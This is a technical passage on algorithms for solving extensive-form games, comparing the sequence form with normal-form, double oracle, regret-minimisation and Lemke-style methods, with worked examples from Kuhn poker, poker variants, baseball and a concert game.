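The sequence form's linear program is about the size of the game tree, but in very small games the reduced matrix can be smaller. To see which method is faster in practice, von Stengel and colleagues ran both on the delayed-information games, in which players learn each of the opponent's moves one turn late.

### The 2002 experiment

These games give each player separate random payoffs, so they are not zero-sum, and a single linear program cannot solve them. The researchers instead used their pivoting algorithm, which keeps a table of coefficients. At each step, called a pivot, the algorithm swaps one variable for another and recomputes the table, until it reaches an equilibrium.

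The researchers used the same algorithm for both forms, because a matrix game is a special case of the sequence form. For each game they ran both methods from the same 100 starting points, one with all choices equally likely and 99 chosen at random. The two methods almost always found the same equilibrium. The exceptions came from ties, which the algorithm breaks using an arbitrary order of the variables.

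For games of up to six moves, the averages below cover 100 games, or 10,000 runs. Longer games took more time, so the researchers solved fewer of them. They solved 100 seven-move games in sequence form but only 20 as matrices, and they solved 20 games with eight moves and 10 with nine. The program used exact integer arithmetic and ran on a 400 MHz Pentium. The unknowns column counts one unknown for each plan or sequence and one for each equation.

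| Moves | Nodes | Unknowns (matrix / sequence form) | Pivots (matrix / sequence form) | Seconds (matrix / sequence form) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 8 / 16 | 6.6 / 14.6 | 0.001 / 0.003 |
| 4 | 31 | 14 / 28 | 8.0 / 25.2 | 0.003 / 0.017 |
| 5 | 63 | 26 / 52 | 10.0 / 45.8 | 0.017 / 0.142 |
| 6 | 127 | 146 / 100 | 14.8 / 94.1 | 0.71 / 0.89 |
| 7 | 255 | 386 / 196 | 20.5 / 191.8 | 25.4 / 6.0 |
| 8 | 511 | 33,026 / 388 | – / 397.6 | – / 49.8 |
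| 9 | 1,023 | 98,306 / 772 | – / 983.8 | – / 464.3 |

With five moves, the matrix method is about eight times faster. With six, the two methods take nearly the same time, and with seven, the sequence form is four times faster. The matrix method's times also vary more. With six moves, its slowest run took 15.0 seconds, compared with 5.4 for the sequence form, although the matrix method's average was lower.

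The matrix version was too large to store for games of eight or more moves. At eight moves, its table would have had about 33,000 rows and as many columns, or 1.1 billion entries. A present-day computer could hold that, and a large one could hold the 9.7 billion entries for nine moves. At ten moves, however, player 2 has 2^31 reduced plans and the table would have about 4.6 × 10^18 entries. A quarter of a century of better hardware therefore lets the matrix method handle only one or two more moves.

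These games are also a favourable test for the matrix, since merging duplicates removes most of the plans. Card games are less favourable. For Kuhn poker with five cards, which has 181 nodes, the same algorithm would need 1,269 unknowns with the reduced matrix but only 64 with the sequence form.

### Why the matrix needs fewer pivots

A pivot in the matrix version can bring a whole plan into a player's mixture and so change the player's choices at many information sets at once, while a pivot in the sequence form changes only one choice. With seven moves, the matrix method therefore needs about 20 pivots and the sequence form about 190.

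Each pivot updates the whole table, though, so the time it takes depends on the table's size. With seven moves, a pivot takes about 1.2 seconds on the matrix and 0.03 seconds on the sequence form. Most entries in the sequence-form table are zero, which saves further work. The seven-move matrix and the eight-move sequence form have almost the same number of unknowns, 386 and 388, yet a pivot on that sequence form takes only 0.13 seconds.

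In games of up to five moves, the matrix needs fewer pivots and also has a smaller table, because the sequence form needs an unknown for every information set. Once the number of plans becomes very large, the saving in pivots no longer matters. If the time per pivot grew only in proportion to the number of entries in the table, a single pivot on the eight-move matrix would take about two and a half hours on the same Pentium, whereas the sequence form solves the whole game in 50 seconds.

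### Why the time grows with the cube of the tree

Each extra move doubles the size of the tree and makes solving the sequence form six to nine times slower. From five moves to nine, the tree becomes 16 times larger and the solving time about 3,300 times longer. If solving time grew with the cube of the number of nodes, it would be about 4,300 times longer.

Von Stengel and colleagues explain that the running time grows roughly as *N*³, where *N* is the number of nodes, because the number of pivots is roughly proportional to *N* and the time for one pivot is roughly proportional to *N*². The zeros in the table should make pivots faster than that, but the integers gain digits as the game grows, and arithmetic on long integers is slow. The researchers could not round the numbers, because this kind of pivoting becomes unreliable with rounded decimals.

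Zero-sum games are easier because they can be solved with the simplex method for linear programs. In practice, this method also takes a number of pivots roughly proportional to *N*, but good implementations are faster on large games because they stay accurate with rounded decimals. The cubic growth was observed on random games with up to about a thousand nodes and may not hold for other games.

### Poker and inspection games in Gala

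Koller and Pfeffer had compared the two methods on zero-sum games a few years earlier. Their system, Gala, reads the rules of a game written in a small programming language, builds the tree with its information sets, and produces the sequence-form program. For the matrix method, the game theory package Gambit converted the same trees to normal form. The commercial solver CPLEX then solved the linear programs for both methods.

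The tests used Kuhn poker with larger and larger decks, and an inspection game that models on-site checks under arms control treaties. The charts comparing the two methods cover trees of up to 3,000 nodes and show the gap expected between a polynomial method (the sequence form) and an exponential one (the normal form). The normal form could not handle the larger games, so the charts for trees of up to 25,000 nodes show only the sequence form. Kuhn poker with a full 52-card deck has 23,869 nodes and would fit within that range.

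CPLEX needed less than 10 seconds for even the largest poker game, and most of the total time went into generating the sequence form. Inspection games took much longer than poker games of similar size, so solving time depends on more than the size of the tree.

In the eight-card solution, the first player bets fairly often on the lowest card, a little less often on the next lowest, never on the middle cards, and more often again on the high ones. The bets on the lowest cards are bluffs, as in ordinary poker, and the program finds them without any advice about how to play.

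### From the rules to the tree

A short set of rules in Gala can also produce an enormous tree. Blind tic-tac-toe, one of the Gala examples, takes fewer than 20 lines. On each turn a player marks an empty square with either an x or an o, and the opponent learns which square but not which mark. The first player to complete a line of three matching marks wins.

There are 18 possible first moves (nine squares times two marks), then 16 second moves, then 14, and so on. The tree can have up to 18 × 16 × 14 × … × 2 leaves, or about 186 million, although many games end before the board is full. The board size is a parameter in the description, so changing it from three to four doesn't lengthen the rules, but it raises the limit to about 1.4 × 10^18.

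This growth is in the game tree itself, before any conversion to a matrix. The sequence form avoids the further growth from tree to matrix, but its linear program is still as large as the tree.

### A baseball plate appearance

Ferrando and Kohn's baseball model shows both kinds of growth in one game. For each pitch, the pitcher chooses one of eight combinations of pitch type and location, and the batter decides whether to swing without knowing the choice. One of seven results then occurs at random, with probabilities estimated from Major League data. The plate appearance ends with a hit, an out, a fourth ball or a third strike, so it lasts at most six pitches.

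The pitcher knows everything that has happened, so each history that leads to another pitch is a separate information set. Each pitch has 8 × 2 = 16 combinations of choices. After 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 pitches, there are 1, 2, 4, 7, 10 and 10 orders of balls and strikes that leave the plate appearance undecided. The number of information sets is therefore at most

1 + 2 × 16 + 4 × 16² + 7 × 16³ + 10 × 16⁴ + 10 × 16⁵ = 11,170,849

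The number would be smaller if some results were impossible, such as a ball after a swing. Ferrando and Kohn use a looser bound of about 32^6, roughly a billion.

The pitcher has eight choices at each information set, and so up to 8^11,170,849 plans, a number with about 10 million digits. The batter has one information set for each of the pitcher's, with two choices at each, so the number of the batter's plans has about 3.4 million digits. A computer can store the game tree, which has up to 1.5 billion nodes, but nothing could store the normal-form matrix.

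Ferrando and Kohn used the sequence form to solve the shorter version, in which the pitcher has three choices, three balls make a walk, and two strikes make a strikeout. Counting histories as before gives these upper limits.

| Quantity | Pitcher | Batter |
|---|---|---|
| Information sets | 769 | 769 |
| Full plans | 3^769 | 2^769 |
| Reduced plans | 3^41, about 3.6 × 10^19 | 2^115, about 4.2 × 10^34 |
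| Sequences | 2,308 | 1,539 |

The game tree has up to 39,220 nodes. The linear program for the pitcher's strategy has 3,078 variables, 1,539 inequalities and 770 equations, which is a small problem for a modern solver. The normal-form matrix would have about 1.5 × 10^54 cells, even after merging duplicate plans.

The solution is an exact equilibrium of the model, not of real baseball. The model uses estimated probabilities, and Ferrando and Kohn assume these probabilities depend only on the current pitch and the batter's decision.

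### When the tree itself can shrink

Under that assumption, Ferrando and Kohn could also solve a version with the usual four balls and three strikes, where the pitcher again has three choices. Its tree has up to 4.7 million nodes, but they did not need a linear program for the whole tree.

The batter learns what each pitch was before the next one, so each new pitch starts a subtree that does not split any information set. Backward induction therefore works pitch by pitch, even though the batter cannot see the current pitch. Each pitch is a 3×2 matrix game whose cells contain the values of the situations that can follow.

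Many of these subtrees are also identical, because the probabilities don't depend on earlier pitches. For example, all histories that lead to two balls and one strike continue in the same way. There are only 12 possible counts, with zero to three balls and zero to two strikes, so solving 12 small matrix games is enough to solve the whole plate appearance.

The method also measures how many runs a bad choice gives up. With a runner on third, nobody out, and a count of three balls and one strike, the worst pitch gives up about 0.56 more runs than the best one. About 4% of plate appearances reach that count.

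Ferrando and Kohn point out that this shortcut fails if the pitcher gets tired or if earlier pitches affect later ones in some other way. Two histories with the same count could then lead to different games. The sequence form would still work, but it would need the full tree.

Poker does not allow this shortcut, because the private cards stay hidden until the end of the hand. In each betting round, a player's uncertainty about the other's cards depends on how the players bet in earlier rounds.

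### Large poker games

Rhode Island hold'em is a poker game that researchers invented for study. Each player gets one private card, two shared cards follow one at a time, and there are three betting rounds. There are 52 × 51 × 50 × 49, or about 6.5 million, ways to deal the cards in order. Including the betting, the game tree has about 3.1 billion nodes.

In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm solved this game exactly with a sequence-form linear program. They first used an automated method to merge situations that differ only by a symmetry of the game, such as swapping hearts and spades throughout. An equilibrium of the merged game gives an equilibrium of the original, so the solution is still exact. According to Bowling and colleagues, 3.94 million information sets remained.

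In 2017, Bowling and colleagues still described Rhode Island hold'em as the largest game solved by this method. Researchers working on larger poker games have since mostly used approximate methods, and Rhode Island hold'em appears to remain the largest poker game solved exactly by this method.

Heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player game with fixed bet sizes, is far larger. Each player has two private cards, and five shared cards follow in three stages. There are about 5.6 × 10^13 ways to deal these cards, and with the betting the game has 3.16 × 10^17 states and 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Merging information sets that differ only in how the suits are labelled leaves 1.38 × 10^13. This is a reduction by a factor of 23, close to the maximum of 24, the number of ways to relabel four suits.

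The size of a linear program for limit hold'em would be proportional to the number of information sets, but solving it would take much more memory than storing it. Bowling and colleagues note that the memory used by efficient linear programming methods grows with the square of the number of information sets. For this game, the memory would have to hold on the order of 10^26 numbers.

They used a variant of counterfactual regret minimisation instead. This method simulates many rounds of the game and keeps a running total, called a regret, of how much more a player would have earned by always making a given choice at a given information set. In the next round, the player favours choices with high regret, and over many rounds the strategies approach an equilibrium. The method needs memory only in proportion to the number of information sets, but it generally never reaches an exact equilibrium.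 Under the basic version's guarantee, reducing the error tenfold can take a hundred times as many rounds.

The computation ran for 68.5 days on 200 machines with 24 processor cores each and used 10.9 terabytes of disk space. After 1,579 rounds, the strategy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (the unit of stakes) per hand. Bowling and colleagues call the game "essentially" solved. They calculate that someone who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years could not reliably tell this strategy from an exact solution.

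The result is still only an approximate equilibrium. It puts the dealer's average win between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand, while an exact solution would give a single number.

Before this, researchers usually treated similar hold'em hands as identical and solved the resulting smaller game. Unlike merging symmetric hands, this changes the game, so even an exact solution of the smaller game can be a poor strategy in the real one. Bowling and colleagues measured the exploitability of several programs built this way and how much each lost against their own nearly optimal strategy.

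| Program | Exploitability | Average loss to the nearly optimal strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 298.1 | 27.4 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 440.8 | 18.9 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 106.0 | 8.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 37.1 | 9.2 |

All figures are in thousandths of a big blind per hand. The 2009 program lost less to the nearly optimal strategy than the 2007 program did, but it was much more exploitable. Results against a strong opponent therefore don't show how far a strategy is from equilibrium.

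| Poker game | Information sets | Solution |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 | exact, by hand, 1950 |
| Rhode Island hold'em | 3.94 million after merging | exact, sequence form, 2005 |
| Simplified limit hold'em | up to 3.8 × 10^10 | approximate, 2012 |
| Limit hold'em | 1.38 × 10^13 after merging | approximate, 2015 |
| No-limit hold'em | more than 10^161 | only smaller versions |

In two-player no-limit hold'em, players can also choose how much to bet, which multiplies the branches at every betting decision. No computer could store even one number for each of the game's information sets. Programs for this game therefore start from a smaller version, with fewer bet sizes and similar hands grouped together.

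## Using the matrix without writing it all down

The sequence form avoids the explosion by not using whole plans. Other methods keep the plans but handle only a few at a time. This works because a player can find the best plan against a fixed opponent strategy without listing every plan, and no player needs to mix more than a small number of them.

### Finding the best plan in one pass

Backward induction finds a best response once the opponent's strategy is fixed. A solver starts at the player's last information sets. At each one, it adds up the payoffs each choice can lead to, weighting each payoff by the probability that chance and the opponent make the moves leading to it, and keeps the choice with the largest sum. It then adds that sum to the value of the player's earlier choice that leads to the set. With perfect recall, there is only one such choice, so a single pass from the leaves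 to the root is enough.

Suppose player 1 in Kuhn poker always bets with a jack or a king, and with a queen always checks and then folds to a bet. The table shows player 2's sums in sixths of a unit.

| Player 2's situation | Player 1 may hold | Check or fold | Bet or call | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J after a bet | K | −1 | −2 | fold |
| J after a check | Q | −1 | 1 | bet |
| Q after a bet | J or K | −2 | 0 | call |
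| Q after a check | – | 0 | 0 | either |
| K after a bet | J | −1 | 2 | call |
| K after a check | Q | 1 | 1 | either |

The largest sums add up to 3, so player 2 wins half a unit per hand. Six comparisons give the same result as checking all 64 columns. With a 52-card deck, a pass over 23,869 nodes finds the best of about 2 × 10^31 plans.

### Every mixture needs only a few plans

Koller and Megiddo proved in *Finding mixed strategies with small supports in extensive form games* (1996) that every mixed strategy is realization equivalent to one whose support is no larger than the game tree. The argument below shows that the equivalent strategy needs at most *L* plans, where *L* is the number of leaves.

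Each plan can be written as a list of *L* numbers, one per leaf, with a 1 if the plan's choices allow that leaf and a 0 otherwise. The mixture's realization weights are the average of these lists, weighted by the plans' probabilities *pᵢ*. If the mixture uses more than *L* plans, their lists are linearly dependent, so there are numbers *dᵢ*, not all zero, for which multiplying each list by its *dᵢ* and adding the results gives 0 at every leaf.

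The numbers *dᵢ* also add up to 0. Suppose the opponent makes every choice with equal probability. Whatever plan the player uses, play ends somewhere, so the probabilities of the leaves that the plan allows add up to 1. Multiplying each leaf's entry by its probability and adding over the leaves then gives 1 for every list, and the sum of the *dᵢ* for the combined lists.

Replacing each *pᵢ* by *pᵢ* − *t* × *dᵢ* therefore changes neither the total probability nor any realization weight. Some *dᵢ* are positive, so raising *t* from 0 eventually brings one probability down to 0, which removes a plan. Repeating this leaves at most *L* plans.

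Player 2's equilibrium behaviour strategy in Kuhn poker gave a mixture of four plans. Adding the weights of the passive plan to those of the plan that both bluffs and calls gives the same result as adding the weights of the plan that only bluffs to those of the plan that only calls. The numbers *dᵢ* are therefore 1, −1, −1 and 1, in the order of the table.

| | Passive | Only bluffs | Only calls | Does both |
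|---|---|---|---|---|
| original mixture | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| *t* = 1/9 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| *t* = −2/9 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

The last two rows are the two mixtures that Kuhn found.

With perfect recall, the limit is even lower. At each information set, a player's realization weights have one fewer free number than there are choices. By the same argument, the limit is one plan more than the total of these free numbers across the player's information sets. That is 7 of the 64 plans in Kuhn poker, and 27 of player 2's 67 million plans with 13 cards.

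The theorem shows that a short solution exists but not which plans it uses. A solver could therefore try every small set of plans for each player, using a linear program to check whether each pair of sets supports an equilibrium. In Kuhn poker, each player has about 700 million sets of up to seven plans, compared with 1.8 × 10^19 sets of any size. A tree with *N* nodes has at most about 2^(*N*²) small sets, whereas the number of all sets can be doubly exponential. Koller and Megiddo used this to build the first exponential-time algorithm that finds all equilibria of any two-player game tree. The sequence form is far faster for finding one equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

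### Wilson's algorithm

Robert Wilson's 1972 paper *Computing Equilibria of Two-Person Games from the Extensive Form* had already shown how to generate the plans as needed. His method adapts the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard pivoting method for matrix games. Each step raises the probability of a new plan for one player and adjusts the probabilities of that player's other plans. The step ends when a plan in that player's mixture drops to probability 0, or when an unused plan of the opponent becomes as good as the ones in use.

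Checking the second condition directly would require examining every unused plan. As von Stengel describes it, Wilson's method first ignores that condition and takes the longest step the first condition allows. It then computes the opponent's best response from the tree. If that plan earns more than the plans in use, the step was too long, so the method shortens it until both earn the same and checks again.

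For example, suppose player 2 starts with the plan that calls with the queen but never bluffs. Player 1's best response is to bet only the king and fold the other cards to a bet. Player 2 then does better by folding the queen and bluffing with the jack, so that plan enters the mixture with probability *b*. Player 1's current plan now earns a total of 1 − 3*b* over the six deals.

| *b* | Current plan earns | Player 1's best response | It earns | The two are equal at |
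|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | bet J; check and call with Q and K | 2 | *b* = 1/2 |
| 1/2 | −1/2 | check and fold J; check and call with Q; bet K | 0 | *b* = 1/3 |
| 1/3 | 0 | no plan earns more | 0 | |

The step stops at *b* = 1/3 after three passes through the tree. The plan of calling with the queen enters player 1's mixture next.

This method finds an exact equilibrium, but its guarantees are weaker than those of the sequence form. Wilson's version does not ensure that the number of stored plans stays small. Koller and Megiddo fixed this in 1996 by tracking the weights of the leaves and removing surplus plans, much as in the proof above. The number of steps can still be exponential, because the Lemke–Howson algorithm takes exponentially many steps on some specially constructed games.

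### Checking inequalities on demand

The polynomial-time algorithm that Koller and Megiddo published in 1992 uses realization weights *x* for player 1 and whole plans for player 2:

maximise *v*, subject to *Ex* = *e*, *x* ≥ 0, and (player 1's payoff from *x* against plan *j*) ≥ *v* for every plan *j* of player 2

For Kuhn poker with 13 cards, this program has 54 unknowns but about 67 million payoff inequalities.

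The ellipsoid method can solve such a program without listing the inequalities. It keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) that must contain a solution, and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, every solution lies on one side of a flat cut through the centre, so the method encloses that half in an ellipsoid with a smaller volume and repeats. If the centre satisfies every inequality, the method cuts away the points with a lower *v*. The number of steps is polynomial in the number of unknowns and the number of digits in the coefficients, however many inequalities there are.

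One best response is enough to test a centre. Suppose the centre consists of *v* = 0 and the strategy in which player 1 bets only with the king and folds the other cards to a bet. Player 2's best response includes bluffing with the jack and holds player 1 to −1/3. This is below *v*, so the inequality for that plan fails and provides the cut. If player 1 earned at least *v* against the best response, all 67 million inequalities would hold.

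A final rounding step makes the solution exact, because some solution has denominators of limited length. The ellipsoid method therefore gives the same guarantee as the sequence form, but it is slow in practice. The sequence form replaces the 67 million inequalities with 53, one for each of player 2's sequences, and adds 26 unknowns, so any linear programming solver can handle the resulting program.

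### Double oracle

McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced the double oracle method in 2003. It keeps a short list of plans for each player and solves the small matrix formed by these lists. It then finds each player's best response to that solution in the full game and adds it to that player's list. If neither best response improves on the small matrix's value, no plan in the whole game does, and the solution is an exact equilibrium.

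In the run below, both players start with the plan that bets and calls only with the king. All figures are totals over the six deals. When best responses tie, the run picks one that bets or calls with the king and doesn't bet the queen.

| Round | Matrix | Value | Player 1's best response earns | Player 2's best response holds player 1 to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 × 2 | −1 | 2 | −3 |
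| 3 | 3 × 3 | −1 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 × 4 | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The last matrix has 16 cells, compared with 1,728 in the reduced normal form.

| Player 1's plan | Passive | Only bluffs | Does both | Only calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bet K; fold J and Q to a bet | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1 |
| bet J and K; fold Q to a bet | 1 | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| bet J; call with Q and K | 0 | 2 | −1 | −3 |
| bet K; fold J, call with Q | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

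Player 1 can play the second row with probability 1/3 and the last with probability 2/3, which gives −1/3 in every column. Player 2 can play the passive plan, the plan that only bluffs, and the plan that only calls with probability 1/3 each, which gives −1/3 in every row. The value is again −1/18 per hand.

### How many rounds double oracle can take

Every round except the last adds at least one new plan, so the number of rounds is finite. *CAP-DO* (2026) gives the general bound as the number of plans missing from the two starting lists, which can be exponential in the size of the tree.

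In *XDO*, McAleer, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested double oracle on a game in which player 1 picks one of two rock-paper-scissors games for both players to play. Player 2 has nine plans but needs to mix only three for an equilibrium: always rock, always paper and always scissors. In 122 of 150 runs from random starting plans, double oracle still added all nine.

Zhang and Sandholm proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) that the number of rounds can grow exponentially even for very simple trees. In their example, chance picks one of *k* small games, both players see which, and each chooses 0 or 1 without seeing the other's choice. In one game, player 2 wins if the choices differ. In the others, player 2 wins only if player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses 1.

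If player 1 always chooses 1, player 2 can win only the first game, so player 2's choices in the other games make no difference. This leaves 2^(*k*−1) tied best responses. If the algorithm breaks ties in the worst way, it adds them one at a time and takes at least 2^(*k*−1) rounds, even though in some equilibrium each player mixes only two plans. With *k* = 50, the tree has 351 nodes and the algorithm can take more than 5 × 10^14 rounds.

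This example depends on unlucky tie-breaking, and it fails if the algorithm adds only plans that improve a player's payoff by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm left open whether a zero-sum tree can force exponentially many rounds without worst-case tie-breaking. They also proved exponential bounds that hold without ties, but for games described more compactly than by a tree. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) still describes a general bound on the number of rounds as hard to obtain.

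Branislav Bošanský and colleagues avoided the problem in 2014 by adding sequences of moves instead of whole plans. Their method solves each restricted game exactly with the sequence-form linear program, and players may combine the allowed moves freely. It needs only polynomially many rounds, so it keeps the sequence form's polynomial-time guarantee, and it can stop before building the whole program.

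XDO also combines moves freely, but it solves each restricted game approximately with counterfactual regret minimisation. Every round except the last adds a new move somewhere, so the number of rounds grows at most linearly with the size of the tree, but XDO halves its error tolerance after each round. Tang, Dinh and colleagues (2023) showed in *Regret-Minimizing Double Oracle for Extensive-Form Games* that the total work can therefore be exponential in the number of information sets. Their variant looks for new moves at regular intervals instead, and its total work is polynomial for any fixed accuracy.

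### Learning over all plans at once

Multiplicative weights is a learning rule for repeated play. Each plan starts with weight 1. After every round, the player multiplies each plan's weight by e^(*η* × payoff), where the payoff is what the plan would have earned in that round and *η* is a small step size. The player then chooses each plan with probability proportional to its weight. If both players do this in a zero-sum game, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. But in the one-decision game with 50 cards, this would mean updating 2^50 weights every round.

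Farina, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Multiplicative Weights for 0/1-Polyhedral Games*, showed how to play exactly the same strategies without storing the plans' weights. Against a fixed opponent, a plan's payoff is a sum over its sequences, so its weight is a product with one factor *b*(*s*) for each sequence *s*. The player stores only these factors. The total weight of all plans then follows the recursion that counted reduced plans, with a factor for each choice:

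W(*s*) = (sum of *b*(*sc*) × W(*sc*) over the choices *c* at set 1) × … × (the same sum at the last set)

If no information set follows *s*, then W(*s*) = 1. When all factors are 1, W(*s*) is the number of reduced plans R(*s*). For the 50-card game, the recursion replaces a sum of 2^50 products with a product of 50 sums of two terms each. The probability of choosing *c* at an information set is *b*(*sc*) × W(*sc*) divided by the sum of these terms over all choices there.

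When player 1 holds the jack in Kuhn poker, all factors start at 1. Checking has two continuations and betting has one, so player 1 initially bets with probability 1/3. Suppose player 2 plays the passive plan in the first round and *η* satisfies e^(*η*/6) = 2. Betting, checking, and folding after a check each have a loss of 1/6, so each gets a factor of 1/2. Calling after a check has a loss of 2/6, so it gets a factor of 1/4.

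| Plan for the jack | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| bet | 1/2 | 4/7 |
| check, then fold | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 2/7 |
| check, then call | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 1/7 |

The update does the same for the queen and the king separately and never lists the 27 combinations. The computation it needs is proportional to the number of sequences. Manino, Gatti and Restelli had used a similar recursion in *Designing Learning Algorithms over the Sequence Form of an Extensive-Form Game* (2017) to count the plans that contain a given sequence. In Leduc hold'em, they compare 337 sequences per player with about 10^14 plans.

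The method approaches an equilibrium but does not compute one exactly. After *T* rounds, the error of the average strategies is at most proportional to 1/√*T*, or to 1/*T* in a version that uses the last round's payoffs to predict the next round's. The current strategies converge much faster if the matrix has a single equilibrium, but Kuhn poker has more than one. Every plan keeps a positive weight, so however many rounds are played, player 1 still sometimes calls with the jack, which no equilibrium strategy does.

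*Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) combines this learning rule with double oracle. Earlier versions reset all plans to equal weights whenever they added one. This version gives the new plan the weight it would have if it had been included from the start, which takes one calculation against the opponent's average strategy. If the old plans have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, the player uses them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

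With *k* plans in the longer list, the error is at most proportional to √(*k*/*T*), provided the penalty for adding plans grows no faster than *k*. Their measurements support this condition, but they did not prove it. The bound also covers only deviations to plans already on the lists, so a plan the method hasn't found could still do better.

### Guarantees compared with the sequence form

| Method | What it stores | Result | Worst case |
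|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence form | weights for both players | exact | polynomial in the tree |
| Search over small sets | one pair of small sets at a time | exact | exponential |
| Wilson, 1972 | plans in use | exact | exponential |
| Koller and Megiddo, 1992 | weights for one player | exact | polynomial in the tree |
| Double oracle | plans found so far | exact | exponential with unlucky ties |
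| Sequence-form double oracle, 2014 | sequences found so far | exact | polynomial in the tree |
| Kernelized multiplicative weights | one factor per sequence | approximate | each round linear in the tree |

Double oracle is most useful when the tree is too large to store. Researchers then replace the exact best response with one learned by trial and error, as they have done for the board game Stratego and the video game StarCraft. Zhang and Sandholm report that tens or hundreds of rounds are typically enough for strong play. With approximate best responses, however, the method no longer guarantees an exact equilibrium, because failing to find a better plan doesn't prove that none exists.

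## Games that are not zero-sum

The linear program for the sequence form works because one player wins exactly what the other loses. When two firms compete or two people negotiate, both can gain or both can lose, so each leaf needs a separate payoff for each player.

This example adapts a game from *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026). Player 1 first chooses to stay out or go in. If player 1 stays out, the game ends with 5/4 for player 1 and 0 for player 2. If player 1 goes in, player 1 then chooses a Bach or a Stravinsky concert, and player 2 chooses one too without knowing player 1's choice. If both choose Bach, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If they choose differently, both get 0.

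The game has two kinds of Nash equilibrium. In one, player 1 goes in and both players choose Bach, and the payoffs are 2 and 1. In the other, player 1 stays out because player 2 would choose Stravinsky with probability at least 3/8, and the payoffs are 5/4 and 0. The game therefore has no single value, unlike a zero-sum game.

The equilibria also cannot be the solutions of a linear program, because every point between two solutions of a linear program is also a solution. Halfway between the two kinds of equilibrium, player 1 stays out half the time and otherwise goes in and chooses Bach. Player 2's only best response is to choose Bach every time, and player 1 should then always go in, so the halfway point is not an equilibrium.

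### Joining the two best-response problems

Let *A* be the sequence-form matrix of player 1's payoffs and *B* the matrix of player 2's. With *y* fixed, player 1's best response solves the same linear program as before, and the dual numbers *p* satisfy *E*ᵀ*p* ≥ *Ay*. The slack of a sequence is the left side of its inequality minus the right side. Multiplying each slack by the sequence's weight and adding gives

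*p*₀ − *x*ᵀ*Ay* = sum of *x*(*s*) × (slack of *s*) over player 1's sequences *s*

No term on the right is negative. The plan *x* is therefore a best response exactly when some *p* makes every term 0, which means that each sequence has weight 0 or slack 0. In other words, player 1 uses a choice only if it is optimal. The same holds for player 2 with *B* and a list of numbers *q*. An equilibrium is thus a solution to these conditions:

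*Ex* = *e*, *x* ≥ 0, *E*ᵀ*p* ≥ *Ay*

*Fy* = *f*, *y* ≥ 0, *F*ᵀ*q* ≥ *B*ᵀ*x*

for every sequence of either player, the weight is 0 or the slack is 0

This is a linear complementarity problem. All its conditions are linear except the last, which is an either-or condition on each sequence. The table shows how two equilibria of the concert game satisfy the conditions, leaving out the empty sequences. In the equilibrium where player 1 stays out, player 2 always chooses Stravinsky.

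| Sequence | Inequality | Both choose Bach: weight, slack | Player 1 stays out: weight, slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: out | *p*₁ ≥ 5/4 | 0, 3/4 | 1, 0 |
| 1: in | *p*₁ ≥ *p*₂ | 1, 0 | 0, 1/4 |
| 1: in, Bach | *p*₂ ≥ 2*y*(Bach) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1: in, Stravinsky | *p*₂ ≥ *y*(Stravinsky) | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |
| 2: Bach | *q*₁ ≥ *x*(in, Bach) | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 2: Stravinsky | *q*₁ ≥ 2*x*(in, Stravinsky) | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

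Adding the two players' sums shows what changes when the game is not zero-sum. The total is

*p*₀ + *q*₀ − *x*ᵀ(*A* + *B*)*y*

which is never negative and is 0 exactly at an equilibrium. In a zero-sum game *A* + *B* is 0, the product of unknowns disappears, and minimising the total is a linear program. Otherwise the product stays, although the problem is still about as small as the tree.

### Lemke's method

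Carlton Lemke published a pivoting method for linear complementarity problems in 1965, and Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel applied it to the sequence form in 1996. The method adds one artificial unknown, *t*, that makes the problem easy to solve at first, and then follows a path of solutions until *t* is 0. The Gambit package uses this method for two-player game trees.

In the version by von Stengel and colleagues, *t* is the probability with which each player must follow a fixed starting strategy. With the remaining probability 1 − *t*, the player chooses freely, but free choices must be optimal against the opponent's whole strategy, including its forced part. At *t* = 1 all play is forced, so the starting strategies satisfy these conditions. At *t* = 0 no play is forced, and the conditions describe an equilibrium.

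The path consists of straight segments. A segment ends when some weight or slack falls to 0. If a weight falls to 0, the slack of the same sequence may then grow, and vice versa. With a fixed rule for breaking ties, there is therefore only one way to continue from each corner.

Suppose player 1 starts by staying out half the time and choosing each concert a quarter of the time, while player 2 starts by choosing Bach three-quarters of the time.

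| *t* | Player 1's free choice | Player 2's free choice |
|---|---|---|
| from 1 down to 5/6 | go in, Bach | Stravinsky |
| stays at 5/6 | moves from Bach to staying out | Stravinsky |
| from 5/6 down to 0 | stay out | Stravinsky |

At *t* = 5/6, player 2 chooses Bach with total probability 5/6 × 3/4 = 5/8, so entering and choosing Bach gives player 1 an expected payoff of 5/4, the same as staying out. The path ends at an equilibrium where player 1 stays out.

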